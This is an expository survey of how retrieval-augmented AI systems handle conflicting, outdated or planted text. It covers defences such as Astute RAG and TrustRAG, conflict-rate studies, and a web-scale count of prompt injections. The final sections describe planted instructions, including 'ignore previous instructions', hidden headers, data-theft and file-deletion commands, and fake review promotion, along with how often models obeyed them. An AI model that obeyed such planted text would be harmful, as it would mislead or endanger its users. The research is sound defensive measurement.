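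Passages can conflict even when all of them are correct. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a test set called RAMDocs in which three causes of conflict occur together. One question is about Michael Jordan's birth year. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, so a good answer gives both. One passage falsely gives 1998, and another is irrelevant to the question.

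RAMDocs has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents each. Between one and three documents support each right answer. Up to two more contain a falsehood, which the researchers made by swapping a name or other detail in a real page. Up to two others are irrelevant or of poor quality. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the false ones.

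Llama 3.3 70B managed this for 32.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini for 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B for 20.6%. These rates are low partly because leaving out one valid answer counts as a failure. All three models date from 2024.

In one experiment, every document was accurate, and each question had two right answers. One document supported the first answer, and one to three supported the second. As this imbalance grew, the score fell by up to 8%, because the models tended to leave out the answer with less support. In another experiment, each of the two right answers had one supporting document, and the score fell by 46% when the researchers added one to three documents supporting the same false answer.

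RAMDocs doesn't separate accidental errors from planted ones, because its swapped details could be an editor's mistake or an attacker's forgery. But it shows a drawback of defences that keep only one answer. If Marlow's gives 30 days for online orders and 14 for shop purchases, a system that treats every disagreement as an error will leave out one of the rules.

### Astute RAG, built for poor search results

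Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, designed a method for poor search results, which they say may be irrelevant, misleading or even malicious. It has the model compare the results with its own knowledge:

1. The model writes a short passage from its own knowledge, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. The system puts this passage with the retrieved ones and labels where each came from.
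3. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict, and drops irrelevant ones.
4. It proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are, and gives the best answer.

When each question came with ten passages from Google, Astute RAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 55.5% to 61.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 53.7% to 59.2%. In a harder test where none of the passages was useful, Claude scored more than 50 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with no retrieval, and Astute RAG recovered nearly all of that loss.

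Wang, Wan and colleagues didn't test planted text, but the developers of a rival defence did.

### TrustRAG, built for attacks

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, started from a weakness of many attacks. If an attacker generates several false passages for one question with the same tool, those passages tend to resemble each other more than honest pages do. TrustRAG uses this in its first stage:

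1. The system turns the retrieved passages into embeddings and sorts them into two clusters.
2. It checks how tightly each cluster is packed and how many words its passages share. It removes a cluster that looks mass-produced, but keeps one that seems to mix planted and honest text.

Its second stage is close to Astute RAG:

3. The model writes down what it knows about the question.
4. It groups the remaining passages with this text and discards those that conflict or are irrelevant.
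5. It decides whether its own knowledge or the retrieved text is more reliable, and answers from that.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods with Mistral-Nemo, a small model from 2024. The table shows their results averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with at most one planted passage per question. It also includes RobustRAG, which has a certified guarantee, for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy without planted text | Accuracy with a planted falsehood | Success rate of the planted falsehood | Success rate of a planted instruction |
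|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 76% | 41% | 54% | 49% |
| Astute RAG | 77% | 69% | 17% | 24% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 73% | 45% | 46% | 49% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 76% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| RobustRAG | 61% | 59% | 15% | 12% |

Astute RAG's protection against noise extended to attacks. It cut the success rate of planted falsehoods by more than two-thirds and that of planted instructions by about half, although its developers had not tested it against either.

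TrustRAG gave little help against accidental errors. Even with no planted text, the search results still had their ordinary faults, and TrustRAG did exactly as well as ordinary retrieval on all three question sets. Astute RAG gained only a point in the same test, so the evidence that it helps with noise comes mainly from the Google results.

The first stage did very little here, as Zhou and colleagues intended, because a single planted passage has no near-copies that would reveal it. Almost all the protection came from the second stage, which compares passages with the model's own knowledge, regardless of who wrote them.

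That also limits both defences. With no documents, Mistral-Nemo got 66% of these questions right. Both methods would help less with facts the model never learned, such as Marlow's refund period.

More false passages also weaken the defence. In the RAMDocs experiment with up to three documents supporting one false answer, Astute RAG's score fell by 46%, the same as for a model without a defence. Astute RAG also did badly on a set of questions that all had several right answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% on these with ordinary retrieval and 15.0% with Astute RAG, probably because the method looks for one most reliable answer.

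TrustRAG's first stage, which looks for tight clusters of similar text, might also remove ordinary pages that are correct. A dozen voucher sites that copied Marlow's correct policy would form such a cluster. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, warn that strict filters lose useful text when there is little poisoning to remove. Their method drops a document only if two tests both flag it. One looks for tight clusters, and the other compares the people, things and relationships in the document with those in a few verified documents.

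### Setting how far to trust the documents

Every method above has a fixed way of settling a conflict. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no such rule can suit every system. They give a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If π is the share of cases in which the documents are right, a fixed rule's average score is

S(π) = π × S(documents right) + (1 − π) × S(documents wrong)

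This is a straight line as π changes. A system that knew π could use the best rule for each value, so its score would never fall below any of these lines.

Pham and Tran tested this with questions whose supporting facts they could leave intact, remove or replace. With a Qwen model, methods that rely on the documents scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong, while Astute RAG scored 40 and −8 (all scores multiplied by 100).

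A typical document-following method scores 70 when the documents are right and −65 when they are wrong. If 90% of the documents are right, it averages 56.5 and Astute RAG averages 35.2. If 25% are right, it averages about −31 and Astute RAG averages 4. The two break even when about two-thirds of the documents are right. Marlow's own well-kept files may be above that level, and a collection of forum posts may be below it.

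Pham and Tran's method lets the operator set π:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the documents. It does this six times, and the system counts how often each note recurs.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful.
3. The model reads the question, the unedited documents and the notes, with each note worded to reflect its estimated reliability. It reports separately what the documents support and what it knows.
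4. A second trained component gives each possible answer a probability. The system adjusts the answers that came from the documents to fit π, then gives the most probable answer if its probability is above one-half. Otherwise it declines to answer.

The adjustment is

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and 0.25 is the share of intact contexts in the training data. Suppose an answer from the documents starts with a probability of 0.6. If the operator sets π to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.98, and if the operator sets it to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.33 and the system no longer gives that answer.

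On their own test, where a quarter of the contexts were intact, this method scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best fixed method and 21.7 for Astute RAG. The advantage disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, because simply following the documents is then the best policy.

Results on other data were mixed. On the *ClashEval* questions, where 89% of the documents had a changed answer, the new method with Qwen beat ten of the eleven other methods and tied with the eleventh, Astute RAG. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, which the model usually got wrong on its own, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for a plain reader.

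Pham and Tran used altered facts and did not test an attacker who adapts to the method. Their reasoning suggests that such an attacker would cause trouble, because the adjustment is exact only if right and wrong documents each look the same in every setting and only their proportions change. Ordinary errors may come close to meeting that condition, and an operator could estimate π by checking a sample. But an attacker can make nearly all the documents for one question wrong while barely changing the average, and can also make false text look more like the reliable kind. A value of π based on ordinary errors would then make the system too trusting on the targeted question.

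### Checking documents before they enter the corpus

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, move the check to an earlier point, when someone uploads a file:

1. The system finds the 30 existing passages most similar to each new one and keeps those from other files that are similar enough.
2. A language model compares each pair and decides whether they conflict.
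3. If they do, the system holds back the new passage until a person keeps one version, keeps both or writes a replacement.

They tested the check on 100 documents and a revised copy of each, with some answers replaced by false ones. A false passage reached the model for 85% of the 200 affected questions without the check and 18% with it. The share of replies with the false answer fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. Accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 63.5%, which could be chance. The simulated reviewer always made the right decision.

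The check doesn't depend on why a passage is false. It could catch a forged returns policy as well as an outdated one, if a correct policy is on file. But it would miss a planted instruction that doesn't contradict anything.

It also has a weakness that could let both honest mistakes and forgeries through. When the language model missed a conflict, the two passages were typically identical except for one name or number, and the model had detected the difference but classified it as unimportant. A page that changes Marlow's 30 days to 7 would differ in this way. The search and the language model together would have caught 59.5% of real contradictions between Wikipedia articles.

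### Whether a search would fetch the text

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the bad text. Amirshahi and colleagues gave the model a chosen document in their main test, Yang, Ma and Du limited the search to damaged articles, and Wang, Prasad and colleagues assembled the documents for each question. Zhou and colleagues ran a search, but they had already put the planted passages in the corpus. Researchers can use these designs to compare adoption rates, but not to measure how often either kind of error reaches users.

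In a further test, Amirshahi and colleagues cut all their documents into overlapping pieces and had a reranker choose the best ten for each question. Adversarial text made up about 92% of the chosen pieces for COVID-19 and 94% for general health, while harmful pages written by people made up 3% and 2%. GPT-4.1 then answered only 24.9% of neutral questions correctly for COVID-19 and 13.0% for general health.

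Much of this imbalance existed before any ranking, because the collection had six adversarial documents for every helpful one. Adversarial text made up 79% of the COVID-19 documents and 77% of the general health documents. For a fairer comparison, we can divide each type's share of the places by its number of documents. An adversarial document then filled about three times as many places as a harmful page on COVID-19, and about six times as many on general health. These ratios are rough, because they depend on rounded figures of 2% and 3%, and documents differ in length.

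Planted text therefore had an advantage in the ranking, as intended. But if the same ratios held on the web, harmful pages would still take more places than planted ones wherever they were more than about six times as common.

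## How often ordinary questions retrieve conflicting text

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) examined the top ten Google results for 1,510 questions that should each have one right answer. The results supported at least two different answers for 25% of the questions, at least three for 10%, and at least four for 3%.

### Google results for questions with one right answer

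Liu and colleagues built the dataset, QACC, from questions labeled unambiguous in AmbigQA, an earlier collection. They used the short snippets that Google shows with each link, not the full pages. Paid annotators, the 12 of 41 applicants who passed an entrance exam, read the snippets and listed the answers they found.

Under their definition, a question q has conflicting context if

aᵢ ≠ aⱼ for some i and j, where aᵢ = φ(q, cᵢ)

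Here cᵢ is one snippet and φ is the reader, a person or a model, who answers the question from each snippet alone. Any two different answers count as a conflict. This definition is looser than logical contradiction, because two statements can both be true and still suggest different answers. For "When did Kendrick Lamar's first album come out?", Google's results pointed to July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. By the same rule, Marlow's 14-day exchange period would conflict with its 30-day refund period if a reader mistook one for the other. Liu and colleagues chose the loose definition because text that only seems to answer the question can also mislead a model.

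The 25% figure is approximate. Only one annotator labeled each question. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, and kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.615 for whether there was a conflict. If about a quarter of the questions were marked as conflicts each time, the two labels differed on about seven of the 50. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the overall rate may still be close. But the rate also varied between parts of the dataset, from 19% of 303 questions to 29% of 394. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so differences between annotators or batches of questions probably contributed.

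Snippets also make conflicts look more common than they are, as the Toyota example showed. On the other hand, QACC leaves out ambiguous and subjective questions, which people often ask. *ConflictRAG (2026)* reports more than one detected conflict for about 68% of 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Pham and Tran cite a figure of 57% for general web queries, from a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues, but don't say how that paper defined a contradiction or how many queries it covered. The rates differ this much mostly because the questions and definitions differ.

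In QACC, nearly 40% of "how" questions had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of "who" questions. Most of the conflicts were between names, times or places, largely because the questions have short answers of that kind.

One answer had the support of at least half the snippets in only 29% of the conflicts. Majority rules therefore apply less often than the example of ten passages about a refund suggests. When the annotators had to pick the right answer, they still most often chose the one with the most support, though they also considered the source and their own common sense. Fewer used the date, which is the best clue when a page is outdated.

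### Why the sources disagree

The CONFLICTS dataset, by Cattan and colleagues, records the cause of each conflict, which QACC does not. It covers 458 search queries, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each query separately and resolved their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. The annotators read extracts from the pages, so they could see more of the surrounding text than QACC's annotators could.

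| What the results showed | Queries | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 35% | When the Titanic set sail |
| Several answers that can all be right | 115 | 25% | What "CI" means in the police (confidential informant or circle inspector) |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | 25% | Whether fasting is good for people with diabetes |
| Outdated information | 62 | 14% | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage (35, 37 or 38) |
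| Misinformation | 5 | 1% | When a television season came out |

Cattan and colleagues point out that these shares don't show how often each kind of conflict occurs in ordinary searches. They took most of their queries from collections that other researchers had built to produce conflicts. One collection has questions about fast-changing facts, another has questions whose answers depend on the place or date, and a third has yes/no questions with evidence on both sides. The 65% of queries with some kind of conflict is a result of choosing these collections.

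The table is more useful for showing what "conflict" covers. In 115 of the 297 conflicts, no source was wrong. In another 115, the sources disagreed about opinion or unsettled research. Only 67 queries had a single right answer and at least one source that contradicted it. Outdated text caused 62 of these conflicts and misinformation caused five. The collection on fast-changing facts raises the count for outdated text, so the twelve-to-one ratio would not hold for every kind of question.

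The annotators labelled five of the 458 queries as misinformation, a category that included honest mistakes. They would normally have given the same label to a planted falsehood that contradicted the other results, so planted falsehoods that they could recognise as false affected at most five queries. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation is rare in the top ten results because search engines push low-quality pages down.

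This count could have missed some planted text. A false refund period that a seller presented as a recent change might have been labeled "outdated information", and a paid review might have been counted as an opinion. If every result repeated the same falsehood, the annotators would have seen no conflict. The searches also date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether people have planted more text since then.

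Counting the causes of conflict across millions of searches would require software that can recognise them, and current software isn't accurate enough yet. Khatri and colleagues tested 13 models on 406 of the same queries in October 2026, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the right category for 70%. Every model did badly on misinformation, though the test had only four cases.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

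Many RAG systems search Wikipedia, which has editors and a policy of citing sources, so it should contain fewer conflicts than the open web. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often it contradicts itself. They drew 700 single-fact statements at random from the November 2024 English edition. Software searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the statements. People checked these and confirmed contradictions for 23, or 3.3% of the sample.

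With 99% confidence, this method would find that between 1.6% and 5.0% of the facts in the whole encyclopedia are contradicted, or between 38 million and 122 million facts. The real total is probably higher, because the software can miss contradictions and nobody checked the facts it didn't flag.

A typical conflict is between two articles whose writers had not read each other's work. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives a birth date that makes him 34. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, 55% were about numbers, and 23% involved numbers that differed by only one, often a year. Models tended to repeat small errors like these in *ClashEval*.

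The 3.3% is a share of facts, not questions, and a contradiction affects a user only if the search fetches the wrong page. Semnani and colleagues came closer to a rate per question by turning questions and answers from AmbigQA into statements. They found that Wikipedia contradicted 4.0% of these, plus or minus 1.1 points.

QACC drew on the same collection and found conflicts for 25% of its questions. Part of the gap must exist because the web has many more careless and outdated pages than Wikipedia. Part comes from the definitions, because Semnani and colleagues required a real contradiction, while QACC counted any two different answers. Nobody has applied both definitions to the same search results, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

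### Highly distracting passages

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) counted how often a search returns distracting passages. They used Amiraz and colleagues' distracting-effect score, computed with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, and called a passage highly distracting if it scored above 0.8. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify useless passages.

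The questions came from three standard sets, and the corpus was Wikipedia as of August 2019, split into 27 million passages. The table compares a keyword search with an embedding search, each with and without a reranker. The last column shows how often Qwen answered correctly from the top ten passages.

| Search method | Questions with a highly distracting passage in the top five | In the top ten | Qwen's accuracy with the top ten |
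|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 37.1% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| Keyword search with reranker | 49.3% | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Embedding search | 49.8% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| Embedding search with reranker | 52.7% | 65.5% | 70.2% |

Better search methods returned more distracting passages, as in the earlier experiments. They also found more of the useful ones, and accuracy rose by more than 15 points from the first row to the last. A company that switched to a worse search tool to avoid distracting passages would get more wrong answers.

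The rate depended heavily on the questions. With the best search method, 44.6% of questions from a trivia collection had a highly distracting passage in the top ten results. The figure was 76.0% both for real Google questions and for questions about lesser-known people and things.

The evidence does not fully support Cuconasu and colleagues' conclusion that search returned passages that lowered accuracy for more than 60% of their questions. A high distraction score means that Qwen would answer from the passage if it had no other, but in these tests it usually had a useful passage too. In a separate test with one useful passage, adding a highly distracting passage lowered Qwen's accuracy by about six points. Fewer of the passages would count as highly distracting for a larger model.

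### Passages fetched for medical questions

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check whether a search retrieved the information needed for a good answer. They used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They drew up 1,924 essential facts from expert answers and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of the facts for its question.

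Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant. The share was 28.1% for patients' questions and 15.5% for exam questions, which often describe a case without naming the disease. For 31% of all questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the essential facts.

The other 78% of passages counted as irrelevant, a category that would include even an accurate article on the right disease if it lacked the essential facts. Some passages were plainly off-topic. A question about whether poison ivy is contagious retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B included some of that material in its reply.

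These passages made replies less likely to be factual. Experts rated 68.0% of GPT-4o's replies as factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it. For Llama, the share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Llama also left out more essential facts when the search missed them. It included them in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% for the same facts when it answered without any passages. A patient would have trouble noticing such an omission, because the reply contains no false statement to check.

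Newer models had the same problem. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues had a model reason about each question before searching, and filtered out passages that looked irrelevant. This recovered most of the loss, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly better with no passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what the usual medical collections contain. The result might be different for a new drug or a hospital's own rules, which no model could have learned in training.

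Kim and colleagues did not count contradictions. *Contradictions in Context (2025)* used software to score candidate documents in searches for healthcare questions. The largest group, 5,492 documents, had high contradiction scores but only moderate similarity to the question, perhaps because such documents discuss the same condition at different times or with different methods. These figures count documents, so they don't show how many questions had a conflict.

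Health answers can also disagree on the same results page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets (2025)* compared Google's AI summary with the highlighted extract from a web page for 322 queries about babies and pregnancy, and found that 32.3% of the pairs were inconsistent.

### From a conflict to a wrong answer

The frequencies above concern exposure, and a user whose assistant retrieves conflicting text may still get the right answer.

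QACC gives an idea of the difference. The table shows how often three 2024 models gave exactly the expected answer when the prompt included one worked example. The scores are low partly because a correct answer in other words counts as wrong.

| Model | Questions without a conflict | Questions with a conflict | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.1% | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 35.8% | 48.7% |
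| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0% | 42.5% | 49.6% |

The models did 9 to 17 points worse when the results conflicted. Conflicts may not have caused the whole gap, because the two columns contain different questions, and harder questions may produce more conflicts. Even if they did, they occurred for only about a quarter of the questions, so they would have lowered overall accuracy by about three points for GPT-4o-mini and between four and five points for Claude.

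Two simple remedies didn't help GPT-4o-mini. Telling it to follow the majority lowered its accuracy on the conflicting questions from 42.5% to 40.6%. When Liu and colleagues kept only results from websites they trusted, its answers overlapped less with the correct ones, even on questions where the results had conflicted. The filter presumably removed useful passages along with bad ones.

Results on CONFLICTS support the same conclusion. It has 228 queries with a single right answer, and in Cattan and colleagues' tests with an ordinary prompt, six model setups included that answer in 87 to 92% of their replies. Most of these queries had no conflict, so the rate for the 67 that did could be lower. Even if every failure occurred among those 67, the models would still have included the right answer for 57 to 73% of them.

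A reply can include the right answer and still confuse the reader. One model gave the correct premiere date for a television season, then added the false date from another page as the release date. Models had more trouble with contested topics. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash presented the different views neutrally for only 36% of queries with conflicting opinions, compared with 73% when it first had to name the type of conflict. One-sided replies would not count as factual errors, but someone with diabetes who asks about fasting should hear that the research is divided.

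More recently, *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The models received ten Google results for each question and chose between two answers. Software then identified replies containing a claim that some of the results supported and others contradicted. The models chose correctly in 77 to 83% of those cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For three of the four, this was within two points of their accuracy on all the questions, so a conflict in the results was hardly a sign of a wrong answer. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 77% in those cases and 85% overall. The models may have seen this well-known test in training, so they might do worse on unfamiliar questions.

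Even highly distracting passages often don't change the answer. With the best search method in the tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, about 66% of questions had such a passage in the top ten results, and Qwen answered about 70% of questions correctly. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so Qwen must have answered at least roughly a third of the questions correctly despite a highly distracting passage.

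Conflict rates also leave out wrong answers that all the sources share. If all ten results gave Marlow's old 60-day period, QACC would record no conflict.

### What assistants fetch in daily use

Researchers selected the questions and ran the searches behind all of these figures. The political claims in RAGuard and the disputed claims in DRUID are even less typical of ordinary use. There seem to be no published figures from a public assistant's logs on how often the passages it retrieved disagreed, although the companies that run assistants could calculate them.

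There also seems to be no public figure for the share of chatbot questions that trigger a search, and without one we can't convert a rate per search into a rate per question. Suppose a quarter of searches returned conflicting text. If an assistant ran searches for 30% of questions, 7.5% of all questions would be affected, but if it ran them for 80%, the share would be 20%. Assistants may also reword the question, search several times and read whole pages, so the passages they retrieve can differ from Google's top ten snippets.

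Even less is known about private document collections such as Marlow's help pages, and public documents are a weak substitute. *Privacy Washing (2026)* looked for contradictions inside companies' privacy policies. Software picked out suspicious pairs of statements, and a panel judged those from 142 companies, confirming at least one contradiction for 57 of them, or 40%. Another 96 companies had no pairs that reached the panel, so the confirmed share of all 238 was 24%. Both figures may be too low, because the software could have missed contradictions. A folder of manuals from different years could easily contain more contradictions than a privacy policy, which is a single document that lawyers have usually checked, but this study can't show how many more.

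A company could measure the problem in its own system. *EnterpriseRAG (2026)*, a benchmark for imperfect retrieval in companies, includes a prompt that asks a model whether any of the fetched passages contradict each other about a fact, and whether that affects the answer. Marlow's could run a similar check on logged questions and have an employee find the cause of each conflict. Someone should also read a sample of the questions where the check finds no conflict, since models miss many contradictions.

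Such a check would measure ordinary errors much better than planted ones. If outdated pages affect 10% of customers' questions, a random sample of 500 would estimate that rate to within about three points. If planted text affects one question in 1,000, the same sample has a 61% chance of containing none. Marlow's would need to read the results for about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one case, and the employee would still have to recognise the text as planted.

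## How often web pages carry instructions planted for AI systems

People who plant instructions tend to use the same few phrases, so software can search for them. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such phrases and confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari and Acharya processed about half of its October 2025 edition, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is the part of a web address that names the server, such as shop.example.com). They worked in three steps:

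1. They collected known attack phrases from research papers, blog articles and documented attacks, then added variants, such as "commands" in place of "instructions". This gave them 3,963 phrases.
2. Software searched every page for all the phrases at once, including the technical headers that a server sends with a page. It found 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages.
3. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups with similar surroundings and decided whether the text gave an AI system an order or only discussed such orders. They confirmed 12,075 instructions.

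The third step removed more than half of the matches and 714 of the 999 hosts. Many pages with the phrase "ignore previous instructions" are tutorials or news stories about attacks. Sewani, writing for the security firm Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, also notes that security writers explain attacks using the same phrases that reveal them. A count based on phrases alone would therefore be much too high.

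The confirmed pages belonged to 285 hosts, about one in every 87,000. The number of pages depends heavily on a few hosts, because a site owner can put the same line on every page. Four of the ten most common wordings each came from a single host that repeated it on hundreds of pages. If a few owners removed these lines, the rate of eight per million could fall noticeably.

Site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions, and people who had posted content such as job advertisements wrote 18%. Only 2% came from comments and other user posts, on 127 pages in all. This search therefore found few examples of one worrying possibility, an outsider slipping an instruction into the comments of a trusted site.

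### Pranks, protests and promotion

To study the purposes of the instructions, Khodayari and Acharya added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. They had searched both services for the attack phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how often pages carry such instructions.

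| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Print the word "cabbage" five million times |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not use this text for training |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Begin a job application with "I AM A BOT" |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 139 | Write a positive review of an Excel tutorial |
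| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Email a copy of the prompt, with a limerick about cheese |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some instructions had several purposes.

The most common wording, found on 2,722 pages, was an instruction to return random numbers. Many of the people who wrote these instructions seem annoyed with the companies that collect their pages for training, and their main targets are crawlers and scrapers. A person whose assistant reads such a page might get a useless summary, but would probably notice.

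Reputation manipulation matters more to somebody choosing a shop or a hotel, because a flattering answer looks like any other answer. It accounted for about one instruction in ten. This group was also concentrated, with 542 of its 1,521 instructions coming from two hosts. Those 542 demanded that AI systems cite the page as a source. Another 48 promoted job candidates to software that screens applicants.

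Attempts at data theft were very rare. Of the 13 found, nine asked the AI system to reveal its standing instructions, and four asked for secrets such as passwords to other services. Another 157 instructions, which the table counts under disruption, contained commands to delete files or databases. Only an AI system that can run commands could carry these out.

### Hidden text and how long it stays

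About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays. Just over half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before the page itself. Others were in comments in the page's code, or in structured data that site owners write for search engines.

The remaining 4,608 were in the body of the page, where a visitor could in principle have read them. Khodayari and Acharya opened these pages in January 2026 and found only 236 instructions in plain view. Page authors had concealed 2,703 others, for example by matching the text's colour to the background, shrinking it, or covering it. Most of the rest had disappeared.

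An instruction hidden from people may also be hidden from an AI system. Many assistants receive only the text of a page, not its headers. About 45% of the instructions in the Common Crawl pages were in headers, so the figure of eight pages per million includes many that could not affect these assistants.

The instructions often stayed online for a long time. Khodayari and Acharya looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an instruction at that point, as did 93.1% of those with a copy from three months earlier. These figures leave out instructions that were removed before October 2025, because the search started from pages that still had one then. By January 2026, though, about a third of the instructions in the body of a page had gone, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.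 Snapshots could also easily miss a page that an attacker needs for only a week.

The rate of planted instructions was lower among the 10,000 most visited domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Job boards, web hosts, shops and phone companies had raised rates, even among some well-known sites, while banks and airlines had low rates. Search engines tend to favour established sites, so an ordinary search should be safer than a random choice of pages.

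### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and Acharya then tested whether the instructions worked. They removed duplicates, picked 100 instructions at random, and took one real page for each. Thirteen models summarised every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers read each reply to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable reply | Followed it, as a share of usable replies |
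|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| The full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The last column corrects for failed trials by dividing the first rate by the share of trials that did not fail. HTML and full responses are long, and some models ran out of room before they could answer. These failures don't show whether a model would have followed the planted instruction. The correction is small, and plain text remains the riskiest format by a wide margin. The correction assumes that the models would have treated the pages they failed on like the others. Snapshots give the cleanest comparison with plain text because few snapshot trials failed.

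For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six hidden instructions, including one to tell the user that the £52 subscription was free. Software that extracts a page's text ignores the styling that makes some of it invisible, so four of the instructions came through looking exactly like the rest of the page. The software dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image description. A model given the HTML instead could have detected that someone had hidden the text, which is a good reason to distrust it.

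Converting a page to plain text therefore removes some instructions and disguises others. If any of the 100 instructions in Khodayari and Acharya's sample were in headers or comments, the plain-text version would have left them out, and the rate among instructions that reached the model may have been higher than 3.9%.

The three smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all formats, the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 mini, followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in about a quarter of their replies. In six trials, a model recognised the instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

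These rates are far below those in many laboratory attacks, such as the planted instructions that made GPT-4o-mini give an attacker's answer 94% of the time. Laboratory attackers write for a particular question and often refine their wording, whereas little effort went into a web page's demand for five million cabbages. The average also gives every distinct wording the same weight, so the request for random numbers counted no more than a line that appeared once. The average is therefore more representative of the variety of instructions on the web than of a typical page that carries one.

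The trials tested only summaries. Khodayari and Acharya caution that an agent with tools could be more or less vulnerable, depending on its design and its task.

### Google's scan

Google's security team also searched Common Crawl, and its results, published in April 2026, support the same general conclusion. The team used software to find common phrases and Gemini to assess whether the suspicious text was related to the page's subject, and then people checked what was left.

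The malicious examples were crude. Some were instructions to collect internet addresses and login details and send them to an email address, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Many of the people who planted the instructions seemed to be experimenting or joking. Instructions on one site directed AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

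Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that pace continued, the number would roughly triple in a year. But Google did not publish the number of cases, and a rise from 50 to 66 would be much less informative than one from 5,000 to 6,600. Even if the rate Khodayari and Acharya found tripled, only a tiny share of pages would carry planted instructions.

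### Counts from companies that sell protection

Several security companies have published findings, but they sell defences against these attacks, so they have a reason to make the threat look large. Most of their reports give examples or percentages without a total.

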